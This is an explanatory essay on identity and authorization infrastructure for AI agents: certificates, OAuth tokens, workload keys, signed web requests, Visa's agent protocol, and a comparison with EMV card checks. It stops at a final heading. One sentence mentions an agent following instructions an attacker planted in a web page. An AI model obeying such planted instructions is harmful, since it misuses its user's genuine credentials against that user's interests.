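# Identity and authorization infrastructure for AI agents, with lessons from card payments and electric-vehicle charging

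## Keys, certificates and delegated authority

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as purchases or data requests, on behalf of a user and with that user's authority. The user may be a person or an organisation. The company that runs the agent and is responsible for it is called the agent operator. Identity and authorization infrastructure for agents consists of the cryptographic keys, signed records and shared rules that shops, banks and web services use to decide whether to accept an agent's request. Web browsers, payment cards and electric cars have relied on most of these parts for years, and much of the standards work of 2025 and 2026 aims to adapt them to agents.

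A small purchase makes the problem concrete. A user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for at most €300. The agent finds a merchant that has seats but has never met this agent. The merchant is then the relying party, meaning whoever must decide whether to accept a credential, and before it takes the order it has to learn four things:

- who is acting, which means both the agent and the operator behind it
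- for whom the agent is acting
- within what limits (two tickets, this concert, €300 in all)
- whether all of that still holds, since the user may have called off the errand an hour ago, or a thief may have copied the operator's keys

*Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kalyanasundaram, sums up most of this in one question, "who is acting, on whose authority, and within what limits?", and observes that for agents the answer is usually improvised. Often the agent works inside the session of the user who launched it, so no one can tell from the logs which of the two acted. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, lists shopping on Amazon among the uses of agents and criticizes early deployments for falling back on outdated identity practices.

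### Keys and signatures

Software generates a private key and a public key together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Software computes a number called a digital signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

An example with small numbers shows how RSA, one of the older signature schemes, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The merchant raises 16 to the power 3, gets 4,096, divides by 33 and finds the remainder 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5" on the way, the check would fail. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11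 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers of more than six hundred digits to make this factoring impractical. Because real messages are also longer than one digit, software first reduces a message to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the message changes, and signs the hash.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't identify the signer. If an agent sends a merchant an order, a signature and a public key, the merchant can confirm that the three belong together but can't tell whose agent it is, because a fraudster can generate a key pair in a second.

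### Certificates and the chain to a root

A certificate is a statement, signed by a third party called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given party. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the form that internet software uses. A certificate contains a serial number, the issuing authority's name, a start and an end date, the holder's name and the holder's public key. Most also include extensions, such as a list of permitted uses for the key. The authority's signature covers all of this, so it is safe to send a certificate over an untrusted network or keep it in unsecured storage. How far a certificate can be trusted depends on what the authority checked before signing. Under the profile, an authority may test whether the applicant holds the private key,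 but it may also rely on the applicant's assertion.

To check the authority's signature, the merchant needs the authority's public key, which must itself be verified. The chain of checks ends at a root authority, one of a few whose public keys the merchant's software starts out with and trusts directly. A root authority signs certificates for other authorities, and those sign certificates for companies, servers or devices. The authorities, their rules and the software that issues, checks and withdraws certificates make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI. No calculation can determine which roots the merchant should install. In the procedure of Cooper and colleagues, the root's key is an input, and the merchant trusts it because it arrived by some reliable route outside the procedure.

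Suppose the agent presents two certificates. One carries its operator's name and the signature of an authority B. The other is B's own, with the signature of a root A whose key the merchant holds. The merchant's software begins at the root and works down towards the agent, using A's key and A's name to check B's certificate:

1. Signature: A's public key must verify the signature, and the issuer's name on the certificate must be A's.
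2. Dates: the current time must fall between the start and the end date.
3. Permitted use: the certificate must mark B as an authority that may sign other certificates. It may also cap how many further authorities can follow in the chain.
4. Revocation status: A must not have withdrawn the certificate before its end date.

If every check passes, the software uses B's key and name to repeat the checks on the operator's certificate, which this time must permit the use the agent is making of it. If any check fails, the merchant rejects the whole chain. It must also reject a certificate with an extension that the issuer marked as critical but the merchant's software cannot process.

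Two tools are common for the fourth check. A revocation list, which an authority reissues at regular intervals, is a dated, signed list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates. An online status check queries a service for the current status of a particular certificate.

Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so the merchant must also check that the agent holds the matching private key. It sends the agent a fresh random number to sign with that key, which someone who had only copied the certificate could not do.

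The merchant now knows which operator it is dealing with, but nothing about the user or the €300. An authority could in principle write this information into a certificate, but a certificate typically lasts for months, while the errand takes an afternoon. Cooper and colleagues expected that separate tools might be a better way to convey many of a holder's attributes.

### How a user lends authority

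The problem of letting software act on a user's behalf arose on the web well before AI agents. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She could give the printing service her password, but the service would have to store it and would have unlimited access to her account, as would anyone who broke into its systems. She could end that access only by changing the password, which would also lock out every other service she had given it to.

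OAuth replaces the password with a narrower credential. It has become so common that, as Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, points out, anyone who has let an app read their calendar has probably used it. In the ticket case, if the user already has an account with the merchant, it would run like this:

1. The agent sends the user to an authorization server, a service that the merchant trusts to handle approvals, with a request for permission to buy tickets.
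2. The user signs in there and approves. The agent never sees the password.
3. The server returns a one-time code by way of the user's browser, and the agent exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The agent attaches the token to its order.
5. The merchant's service checks the token and fills the order or refuses it.

An access token is a string of characters that represents a scope (the limits on what the holder may do) and a lifetime, which is often short. The service either looks up the token's permissions or reads them from the token itself, which in that case is signed to guard against tampering. A user who gives an app a token is delegating, or passing part of their authority to another party. The user can end the delegation without changing their password or affecting any other app's access.

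This takes care of the approval, but the merchant must already trust the authorization server, and the server needs some way to recognise the agent. A certificate chain can help the server identify an operator it has never dealt with. Limits on the purchase are harder to communicate, because each authorization server defines its own scope values and no central registry of them exists. "Two tickets, at most €300" therefore has no standard wording that an unfamiliar merchant would recognise. The basic design is also of limited use once the agent hands part of the job to a second agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge in *AI Identity* that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but has no way to chain several. In September 2026, the working group that maintains OAuth held a series of meetings on whether the protocol's old assumptions still hold, including, Flanagan reports, its assumption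 about how much a human takes part.

### Stolen tokens

Access tokens come in two sorts, which differ in what a thief can do with a stolen one. Jones and Hardt (2012), in a companion specification that shares the main title *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that works equally well for anybody who possesses it. If the agent's token leaks from a log file or a hacked server, the thief can place orders until it expires, which takes an hour for their sample token. Signing the token does not prevent this, because the thief presents it unaltered.

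The alternative is to tie the token to a key, as *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) does. When the agent asks for a token, it shows the authorization server a public key and proves with a signature that it holds the matching private key. The server binds the token to the public key. With each later request, the agent signs a new proof that covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The merchant's service checks the signature and confirms that the token is bound to the key in the proof. Someone who has stolen only the token cannot produce a valid proof because they don't have the private key.

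The proof gives purchases only limited protection, because it covers the address of the request but not the body, where an order would normally state the number of seats and the price. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body in transit, but this gives the merchant no signed record of what the agent ordered. They also concede that malicious code running inside the client application can have it sign proofs, and they see no likely defence against that at this level. An agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a web page poses much the same problem, because its key and token are genuine.

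### Who is this, and may it do this?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. The certificate check and the signed random number are used for authentication, and the access token for authorization. Either can succeed without the other. An agent from a well-known operator may have a valid certificate but request €400 worth of tickets when its user allowed €300. A stolen bearer token may authorize the purchase even though the merchant does not know who is presenting it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares the identity layer now being built for agents on the web to learning who is knocking, after which the householder must still decide whether to open the door.

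Otsuka and colleagues cite second-hand figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as parties with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings used by several programs. Sharing a key creates the same problems as sharing a password with the photo printer. Whoever receives the key cannot tell which program sent it, and the company cannot withdraw it from one program without cutting off the rest. Basic questions were still unsettled in early 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST requested advice on questions including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

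Kalyanasundaram wants to extend the existing tools to agents and treat any new mechanism as a last resort. Otsuka and colleagues argue that systems designed for humans cannot simply be extended to agents and that the work has to start from first principles. In their view, a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do, because the same model may respond differently to the same input. That seems right, but it is mainly an objection to extending the authorization tools. Signatures can be verified in the same way whatever the model writes, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate authentication as the most mature part of the standards they review. The open question is how to define a permission precisely enough for software that chooses its own actions.

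### Why compare agents with cards and cars

Card payments and electric-vehicle charging are useful comparisons because both had to establish trust between rival companies' machines with money at stake. A shop's terminal can accept a card from a bank the shop has no dealings with, partly because of certificates. Under Plug & Charge, a car uses certificates to identify itself to a charger through the cable, and the session is billed to its owner's contract, even if different companies built the car, run the charger and hold the contract. The charging industry also had to argue about who should run the root authorities. ChargeUp Europe's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) for EV Charging*, a trade association paper from December 2021, called for common rules but several root authorities, so that a failure at one would not stop the others. It also called for these authorities to work together,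 so that a car exported to another market could still charge there. A merchant dealing with an unknown AI agent needs much the same arrangement.

Agents differ most from payment cards and electric cars in how the purchase is decided. The chip in a card and the charging controller in a car follow fixed rules, and a person has usually made the choice by tapping the card or plugging in the cable. An agent, however, has to interpret instructions. Kalyanasundaram notes that its behaviour depends on the data it encounters, so the same identity may attempt very different actions from one run to the next. An agent given €300 to book two seats must decide for itself whether the booking fee counts towards the limit and whether seats in different rows are acceptable. Its order would carry the same certificate and token whatever it decided.

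## What counts as an agent's identity

The ticket merchant first has to learn who is acting, and "agent identity" can refer to at least five things. It can mean the AI model, such as a particular version of a language model, or the product, which is the software a developer builds around a model, with its instructions and tools. It can also mean a single running copy of that software, the operator, or the user. All five play a part in buying two concert tickets, but they are useful to the merchant in different ways.

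| The name refers to | What the merchant can do with it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Refuse a model with a known weakness | Thousands of unrelated agents may use one model, and a model can't pay a bill or appear in court |
| The product | Block a faulty version, or admit software the merchant has tested | A block also hits every customer whose copy works properly |
| The running copy | Cut off one misbehaving program and trace its orders in the logs | The copy owns nothing and may exist for only a few minutes |
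| The operator | Block all of its agents, bill it under a contract, sue it | The merchant still doesn't know whether this customer wanted these tickets |
| The user | Find the right account, charge it, sue the customer | The merchant can't tell whether the user, the agent or a thief placed the order |

None of the five is enough for a merchant to grant access, because it also needs evidence of permission. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service may not need to identify the agent at all. A merchant needs different information to settle a dispute over a wrong purchase than to keep its site from being overloaded.

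### Three awkward cases

Suppose the booking agent starts a sub-agent to compare seating plans. The user and the operator stay the same, and the model probably does too, but the running copy is new. If the sub-agent uses its parent's key, the merchant can't block one without blocking the other. If it has its own key, the merchant needs a record linking that key to the operator and the user. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes a request that starts with a person and passes through several agents to an outside service. The service may receive only the identity of "Agent D", with nothing to identify the person or the agents in between. How much authority each agent should pass on is a separate problem.

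In the second case, the operator replaces the model but keeps the product name, certificate and keys, so the agent looks the same to the merchant. This is harmless for billing or a lawsuit, because the operator is still responsible. But if the merchant tested the agent before admitting it, those results are for different software from what is now running. Changing the agent's instructions can have a similar effect. The OpenID Foundation notes that two agents on the same model may behave in fundamentally different ways if their contexts differ, and that current systems have no standard way to record this.

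*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity that is meant to make a swapped model detectable. It has four parts: a hash of the model, a profile of the agent's behaviour over time, a key pair, and a signed link to a responsible human. The hash changes when an honest operator swaps the model, and if a dishonest operator keeps presenting the old hash, the change in behaviour is supposed to reveal the swap. This would be hard to use in a ticket shop, because one short visit gives the merchant little behaviour to compare and anyone can copy the hash. Special hardware could help prove which model is running, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that their design will work on more machines.

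In the third case, two copies of the agent run on different servers with the same private key. As with shared API keys, the merchant can't tell the copies apart, so if an attacker takes over one, the merchant has to block both. Giving each copy its own key solves this problem. Thornton (2026), in *NIST NCCoE Public Comment*, reports that his small firm, GrokingClaw Labs, already gives each device its own identity when running agents across several machines.

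### Keys for running programs

Large online services consist of many programs that call one another, so their engineers had to identify running programs well before AI agents came along. They call such a program a workload. SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a framework for giving workloads names and keys, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An operator could use them for the booking agent as follows:

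1. When a server starts, a SPIRE helper program on it proves to the operator's central SPIRE server which machine it is running on. It can do this with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
2. The booking agent starts on that machine and asks the helper for an identity. It needs no password or stored key to do so.
3. The helper asks the operating system about the program that made the request, for example which account it runs under and which software package it came from.
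4. If the answers match an entry that the operator's staff registered earlier, the agent receives a private key and a certificate. The certificate contains a name made up of the operator's domain and a path, such as "/agent/booking".
5. The helper replaces the key and the certificate before they expire, often within an hour or so.

This removes the long-lived secret that a thief would look for in a configuration file. It also partly solves the shared-key problem, since copies on different machines get different keys. The copies still get the same name unless the operator registers them separately.

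However, a model swap can go unnoticed. Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE verifies the machine or container (a sealed software package) but not the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Many agents also call a model on another company's servers, so the agent's own container may not change when the model does.

SPIFFE works well within one company, or between companies that have agreed to exchange root keys, but our merchant has no such agreement with the operator. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has a working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) that is developing standards for workloads that cross system boundaries. A request often passes through gateways that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the final recipient never sees the certificate used on the first. In the group's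 draft design, the workload therefore includes a signed token with its name and public key in the request itself, and adds a fresh signature to prove that it holds the private key. This resembles the proof of possession that Fett and colleagues designed for access tokens, except that the WIMSE token only identifies the workload and grants it no permissions.

### Signed web requests

A merchant on the open web needs a method that works with strangers. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets software sign selected parts of a web request. The signer lists these parts, such as the site's name, the page and certain headers, in a fixed order and adds details like the time and an identifier for its key. It signs the resulting text and sends the signature with the list. The recipient rebuilds the text from the request and checks the signature against it. The signer can include a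 hash of the request's body, which would protect the number of seats and the price, but the standard leaves that choice to each application.

Web Bot Auth applies this method to automated visitors. In the 2025 drafts, the bot signs its request and includes the address of a directory where its operator publishes public keys. The merchant fetches the key and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the private key matching a public key at that address, and the address normally identifies the operator.

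This lets the merchant admit operators it knows and block those that have caused trouble. It is much less useful for judging newcomers, because a fraudster can register a domain for a few euros and publish a valid key there. The method also doesn't distinguish between two copies that sign with the same key, and it provides no information about the model.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, having developed it with the internet company Cloudflare. It uses the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth but adds a registry, in which Visa lists the public keys of agents it has approved. The merchant can thus rely on Visa's vetting when it has never heard of the operator. (Whether a card network should hold that position is a question about root authorities in general.) In the version of October 2025, the signature covers these fields:

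| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| @authority | The merchant's domain name | A signature made for one shop fails at another |
| @path | The page the agent requests | A thief can't move the signature to a different page |
| created, expires | The start and end of the signature's validity | The merchant rejects old requests |
| keyid | An identifier for the agent's key | The merchant uses it to look up the public key in Visa's registry |
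| alg | The signature algorithm | The merchant knows which calculation to run |
| nonce | A random value for one use | The merchant rejects a second request with the same value |
| tag | A label for browsing or for paying | The merchant learns what the agent has come to do |

If the key is in the registry and the signature is valid, the merchant knows that an approved agent sent the request and whether it came to browse or to pay. None of these fields contains the €300 limit.

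The agent can send two more signed objects in the body of the request. The first helps the merchant recognise the customer. It contains details such as the country, postcode, network address and device, along with an identity token, which can include a disguised email address or phone number for matching with an existing account. The second is for payment and may hold the last digits of the card, a hash of the card details or an encrypted payment credential, depending on how the merchant takes payment. Both objects repeat the nonce from the signed fields, so a thief can't attach them to another request.

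The protocol therefore covers both the agent and the user, in separate parts of one request. But if a sub-agent signs with its parent's registered key, the merchant sees only the parent. The signed fields also stay the same when the operator replaces the model.

### A certificate format for agents

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes putting more of this information into an ordinary certificate. The proposal is an individual draft with no official standing. Anyone may submit such a draft to the IETF, and no working group has adopted this one. The version of 31 July 2026 expires in January 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

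The profile adds a certificate extension with nine fields. Five are mandatory: a version number, a trust level from 0 to 4, a list of capabilities, the organisation that owns the agent and is responsible for it, and the platform that manages it. The optional fields are a limit on how many times agents may pass on authority, an address for shutting the agent down, a number identifying its class, and the hash of a separate key for signing messages. The certificate must also include a SPIFFE name for the agent.

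An agent at level 0 may only read. Level 1 adds searching and summarising, level 2 allows changes to data, and level 3 allows payments. At level 4 the agent may take irreversible steps such as deleting a database, but only after a human approves each one. To buy the tickets, the agent would need level 3 and a suitable capability, such as "pay". The merchant must check both. A capability is a short name with no amount attached, so the certificate has no standard way to express €300.

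The trust levels may also mean less than they appear to. A level 2 agent must have passed "additional verification", which may include a check on its owner or a search of sanctions lists. Any certificate authority can issue these certificates, so two authorities could assign the same level to agents they had examined quite differently.

Sharif requires authorities to mark the extension as non-critical so that a merchant with older software can still accept the agent's certificate. This is another weakness, because the older software will ignore the trust level and capabilities.

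The profile forbids agents to sign certificates for others, so a sub-agent would need its own certificate from an authority. Two copies of an agent could have separate certificates with separate keys, but the required name identifies an agent such as "procurement-bot", not a particular copy. No field records the model. Sharif recommends that certificates last 1 to 24 hours for an agent that performs a single task and up to 365 days for one that runs permanently. Over a year, the operator of a permanent agent could change its model several times.

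### The software or the running copy

NIST asked about several of these choices in its February 2026 concept paper, including what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should last or disappear with the task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. NIST is considering a project to test existing standards, among them SPIFFE for identifying agents, OAuth for permissions and SCIM for creating, updating and withdrawing identities across systems. The first round would cover agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It would leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't solve the ticket merchant's problem.

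The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by one of the paper's authors. Some respondents had a commercial interest in the answer. For example, SpruceID, which submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), builds digital wallets and credential software.

Drawing on the comments, NIST concluded in August that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It expects consumer agents to be harder to handle than company ones, because a shop has little or no control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring ways to issue agents with authenticators tied to a user.

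NIST had said that its next post would deal with principles for durable agent identity, and on 27 October Booth (2026) and three co-authors published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The broader project is still at the consultation stage. On the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NIST centre in charge offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

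At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the difference between software and a running copy of it in a joint session. In OAuth, the authorization server recognises each application by its client identifier. Flanagan reports that people have not always been precise about whether this identifier names a piece of software or one running copy of it.

The distinction often mattered little for a calendar app, because every copy followed the same code. It matters more for agents, since two copies may have read different web pages and be attempting different things. With one identifier for the software, the server can show a familiar product name when it asks the user for approval, but it can't use that identifier to stop a single bad copy. Giving each copy its own identifier may require the server to track thousands of them, each used for minutes.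 It seems more practical to keep one identifier for the software and give each copy its own key. A sub-agent could then have a new key under the same product name.

### What the identifiers give away

Separate keys create a privacy problem. If a user's agent presents the same key to a ticket shop, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the three can compare records and see that one customer visited them all, even without knowing the customer's name. If an operator uses one key for all its customers, merchants can't use it to tell those customers apart, but a single bad copy of the agent is also hard to block. One compromise is to give each copy a fresh key for every errand or every merchant and have the operator vouch for it.

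Flanagan is particularly concerned about this kind of linking because an agent's requests can reveal more than a person's browsing. Someone who visits several airline websites reveals an interest in flying, but an agent's instructions might specify a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out. No airline needs all of that, but agents may send much of it if the protocols require them to explain their purpose and show who authorized them.

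The existing proposals differ a good deal in what they disclose:

- A SPIFFE name shows the operator's domain and the workload's name. It reveals nothing about the user unless the operator puts a personal detail in the name.
- Web Bot Auth shows the operator's domain and a key. The key can point to an individual if the operator issues one per customer.
- Visa's protocol shows that the agent is on Visa's list and whether it has come to pay. The optional customer object reveals much more, and two shops that receive the same disguised email address can match their records without decoding it.
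- Sharif's certificate shows the owner, the platform and the agent's capabilities, including any that have nothing to do with the purchase. A ticket shop could learn that the agent may also approve purchase orders.
- The design by Ramil and colleagues adds a model hash and a behavioural profile. A profile is useful only if someone collects observations of the agent over time, which also makes its user easier to track.

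The reply to the privacy objection is that an agent can prove its authority without naming the person who gave it. Flanagan makes this point herself. For the tickets, an authorization server could sign a statement that the holder of a certain key may spend up to €300 at this shop today. The merchant would check the signature and the key without needing the user's name. If the server used a new key and reference number for each shop, the shops could not use them to match their records, although a card number or delivery address might still identify the user.

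This is hard to reconcile with the OpenID Foundation's recommendation that each agent's credential link to both the software and the person or organisation behind it, and that every log entry the agent generates include that link. That is reasonable inside a company, where the employer already knows its staff. A shop, however, could make do with a reference number that only the operator or the authorization server can trace to a customer, and ask for the name if there is a dispute. The user would still have to trust whoever can trace the number, since their records would list every shop the agent had visited.

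## How a card terminal checks a payment card

A bookshop in Lisbon can accept a card from an Oslo bank it has never dealt with. The shop is in much the same position as the ticket merchant facing an unknown agent, but the card industry has had working rules for this since the 1990s. The rules are part of EMV, a set of chip-card specifications named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. EMVCo, which six card networks run jointly, maintains the specifications. EMVCo (2026) reports that more than 15.6 billion EMV cards were in circulation at the end of 2025, and that over 97% of in-person card payments used the chip technology.

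Two banks take part in a card purchase. The issuer gave the customer the card, and the acquirer serves the shop. A card scheme, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects them. According to *SoK*, a survey of security research on contactless cards (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025), the shop needs to know that the card is genuine and the money will arrive, while the issuer needs to know that its customer agreed to the payment. The card therefore produces a digital signature for the terminal and a separate code, called a cryptogram, for the issuer.

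### Three levels of keys

The terminal checks the signature with a chain of certificates that always has the same three levels:

| Level | Who holds the private key | What the key signs | How the terminal gets the public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme root | The card scheme | Issuers' certificates | The shop's acquirer or supplier loads it in advance |
| Issuer | The customer's bank | Cards' certificates | From the issuer's certificate, stored on the card |
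| Card | The chip | Data from the current purchase | From the card's own certificate |

*EMV Key Management*, a guide by the security vendor Cryptomathic, describes how a bank joins the certificate chain. The bank generates a key pair and sends the public key to the scheme's certificate authority. The authority signs the key and returns an issuer certificate, along with the scheme's own public key so that the bank can check the certificate. Until the certificate expires, the bank can issue any number of cards without another signature from the scheme. For each card, the bank generates another key pair and signs the public key to create a card certificate. It then writes the card's private key, both certificates and the index number of the scheme's root key onto the chip.

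### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the visitor from Oslo taps her card to buy a €40 book. The contactless specification has eight variants and more than 2,500 pages, so the details differ between schemes, but the signature check runs roughly like this:

1. The terminal and the card settle on a payment application that both support. The application's identifier begins with a code for the scheme.
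2. The terminal sends the card the amount and a fresh random number. The card replies with a list of its capabilities and of the records to read.
3. The terminal reads the records. They include the card number, the expiry date, the two certificates and the index of the root key.
4. The terminal looks in its memory for the root key with this scheme code and this index. If it has no such key, the signature check fails.
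5. Using the root key, it recovers the issuer's public key from the issuer's certificate.
6. Using the issuer's key, it recovers the card's public key from the card's certificate.
7. The card signs the terminal's random number together with a random number of its own, and the terminal verifies the signature with the card's public key.

In steps 5 and 6, the terminal literally recovers the public key from a signature, just as checking the signature in the small RSA example gave back the message. EMV's RSA certificates use this property to save space on the chip. The public key is part of the signed message, so the terminal calculates it from the signature. Any part of the key that doesn't fit is sent alongside the signature, and a hash in the recovered data lets the terminal detect changes.

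A failed check doesn't always end the sale, whereas an internet merchant must reject a broken certificate chain. Under EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022), the terminal records each problem as a flag. The card stores codes for how the issuer wants problems handled. First Data's *EMV*, a payment processor's glossary, lists the options as approving offline, declining offline or going online. One bank may want terminals to refuse a card whose signature fails, while another may want the transaction sent to it online so it can decide.

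None of this identifies the person holding the card. EMV does that with a PIN or, on a phone, a fingerprint or face scan, though small contactless payments often need neither. The card itself, however, is easy to recognise. *Unlinkability of an Improved Key Agreement Protocol for EMV 2nd Gen Payments* (2021) notes that the RSA-based methods of checking a card all involve a unique card identifier. Two shops could use this identifier to match their records of a card, just as they could match their records of an agent that used the same key everywhere.

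### Static, dynamic and combined authentication

Step 7 describes one way to check a card, but EMV has several, and they stop different forgeries. *The EMV Standard* (2020), an academic analysis of the protocol, sets out the three older ones.

In static data authentication, the card has no signing key of its own. The issuer signs the card number, the expiry date and perhaps some other data once, when it makes the card, and the terminal verifies that signature at every purchase. If a criminal takes the data from a card that expired in 2025 and changes the year to 2029, the data no longer matches the signature and the check fails. But if he copies a valid card's data and signature unchanged onto a blank chip, the check passes, because the terminal receives the same data as it would from the original.

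Dynamic data authentication stops this copy from working. The terminal sends a new random number each time, and only the card's private key can sign it. The criminal can copy everything the card sends, including old signatures, but those signatures don't match the new number.

A criminal could still steal a genuine card and put a small device between it and the terminal. The device lets the card sign the random number, so the card passes the check. The card then sends a response that approves the payment, declines it or refers it to the issuer, and the device changes "decline" to "approve" on the way. Cryptomathic describes this gap between checking the card and approving the purchase. Combined data authentication closes it by having the card sign its decision and transaction details such as the amount, along with the random numbers, so the terminal can detect any changes.

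Agents' web credentials differ in much the same way. A bearer token is like a static card, and the proof of possession that Fett and colleagues designed is like dynamic authentication. To match combined authentication, an agent would also have to sign the number of seats and the price, which HTTP Message Signatures allow.

A terminal must use the strongest method that it and the card both support. EMVCo's order starts with XDA, a newer method that also protects data passing between card and terminal, followed by combined, dynamic and static authentication. XDA uses elliptic-curve keys, which are shorter than RSA keys but give similar security. EMVCo's *ECC General FAQ* (2022) presents them as an addition to RSA, which chip cards have used from the start. The static method was still in the 2022 specification despite its weakness. EMVCo has since begun to retire old chip features, but static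 authentication was not in the first group, which Chakrabarty (2025) lists in *Message from the Chair of the EMVCo Board of Managers*.

### The cryptogram for the issuer

The cryptogram needs no certificates, because the card and its issuer already share a secret. They use it as follows:

1. When the issuer makes the card, it encrypts the card number with a master key. The result is the card's secret key, which goes onto the chip.
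2. At each purchase, the chip adds one to a transaction counter. From the secret key and the counter it derives a session key for this purchase only.
3. With the session key, the chip computes the cryptogram over the transaction data, such as the amount, the terminal's random number and the counter.
4. The terminal forwards the data and the cryptogram through the acquirer and the scheme to the issuer.
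5. The issuer derives the same keys from its master key, the card number and the counter, computes the cryptogram again and compares the two.

This way, the issuer doesn't have to store a separate secret for each of its millions of cards. The terminal has neither the master key nor the card's secret key, so it can't check the cryptogram and can only pass it on.

If the two cryptograms match, the issuer can be confident that the card took part and that nobody changed the data on the way. The issuer can also check the counter. According to First Data's glossary, a number that repeats, goes backwards or jumps far ahead may mean that someone has copied the card's data. The issuer looks at the account and runs its own fraud checks before it approves or declines the payment. Its reply can include another cryptogram, which the card uses to confirm that the reply came from the issuer.

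EMVCo's *Quantum Computing and EMV Chip* lists non-repudiation, meaning that a customer can't later deny having given a payment instruction, among the things EMV cryptograms support. In a dispute, a cryptogram is good evidence for the issuer but weaker evidence for a court that doubts the issuer's systems, because the issuer has the same key as the card and could compute a valid cryptogram itself. A signature made with a key that only the card holds doesn't have this problem.

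### Which check matters more

When a terminal has a connection, it relies mainly on the issuer's check. Hofmeier and colleagues report that Visa's contactless cards usually undergo either the signature check or online authorization, rarely both. First Data describes a simplified form of EMV, for countries with fast, reliable networks such as the United States, that sends every payment to the issuer. According to *Post Quantum PCI Use Cases* (2025), a guide from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing security information, terminals and cash machines generally just pass the card's data through.

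A card's signature can't show whether the account is blocked or empty. Suppose the visitor loses her card at noon and reports it stolen at one, and the thief taps it in the bookshop at two. The certificates are still in date and the chip still signs correctly, so a terminal that relied only on the signature would accept the card. The issuer declines the payment because it has blocked the account. It would also decline if the account were empty.

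Terminals still accept some payments offline, where a connection is missing or too slow. EMVCo's main example is public transport, where terminals often have no live connection and crowds must get through the gates quickly at rush hour. PaymentsJournal's *Preparing for Quantum Day and the Risks to Modern Cryptography* adds system outages. In these cases the terminal accepts the payment and sends the cryptogram to the issuer later. If the issuer then declines, the merchant may not be paid, so accepting payments offline is partly a decision about how much to risk. To limit that risk, terminals can send purchases above a set amount online, along with a random sample of smaller ones, and issuers can store their own limits on the card.

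The two checks also depend on different mathematics. EMVCo says that a large enough quantum computer could break the signatures, but that the cryptograms are resistant because they use secret keys shared in advance.

### Getting root keys into terminals

The terminal can check the signature only if it already holds the right root keys. Each card scheme publishes its own, and according to FIS, another payment processor, acquirers, merchants and solution providers receive them and load them into the terminals. Bits' *BankAxept EMV CA* lists the keys for Norway's domestic card scheme with an index, a length and an expiry date. It also forbids test keys in production terminals. If a test key remained in a shop's terminal, someone with access to the matching private key could make cards that the terminal would accept as genuine.

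Visa (2021) told acquirers to make sure that terminals supporting the signature check contained two root keys, a 1408-bit key with index 08 and a 1984-bit key with index 09. Transit terminals needed a third key, and acquirers had to remove all other Visa keys. Removal matters because a terminal trusts whatever key it finds under the index that the card supplies.

EMVCo reviews the keys every year and recommends how long each key length should remain in use, looking ten years ahead. FIS says an expired key must be removed from terminals within six months. The 1408-bit key expired at the end of 2024, so acquirers had until mid-2025 to remove it. Visa's notice moved the longer key's expiry date from the end of 2030 to the end of 2031. FIS later gave 2032, and Forte, also a processor, gives 2033.

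A root key has to remain valid while people still have cards that depend on it. Visa's authority therefore rejects any request for an issuer certificate that would outlast the root key, and a card must not outlast its issuer's certificate. In another payment system, the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's digital currency, expired certificates caused an outage in 2022 (Rafiee and Hupel, 2025, *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure*).

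### Why one scheme can run all this

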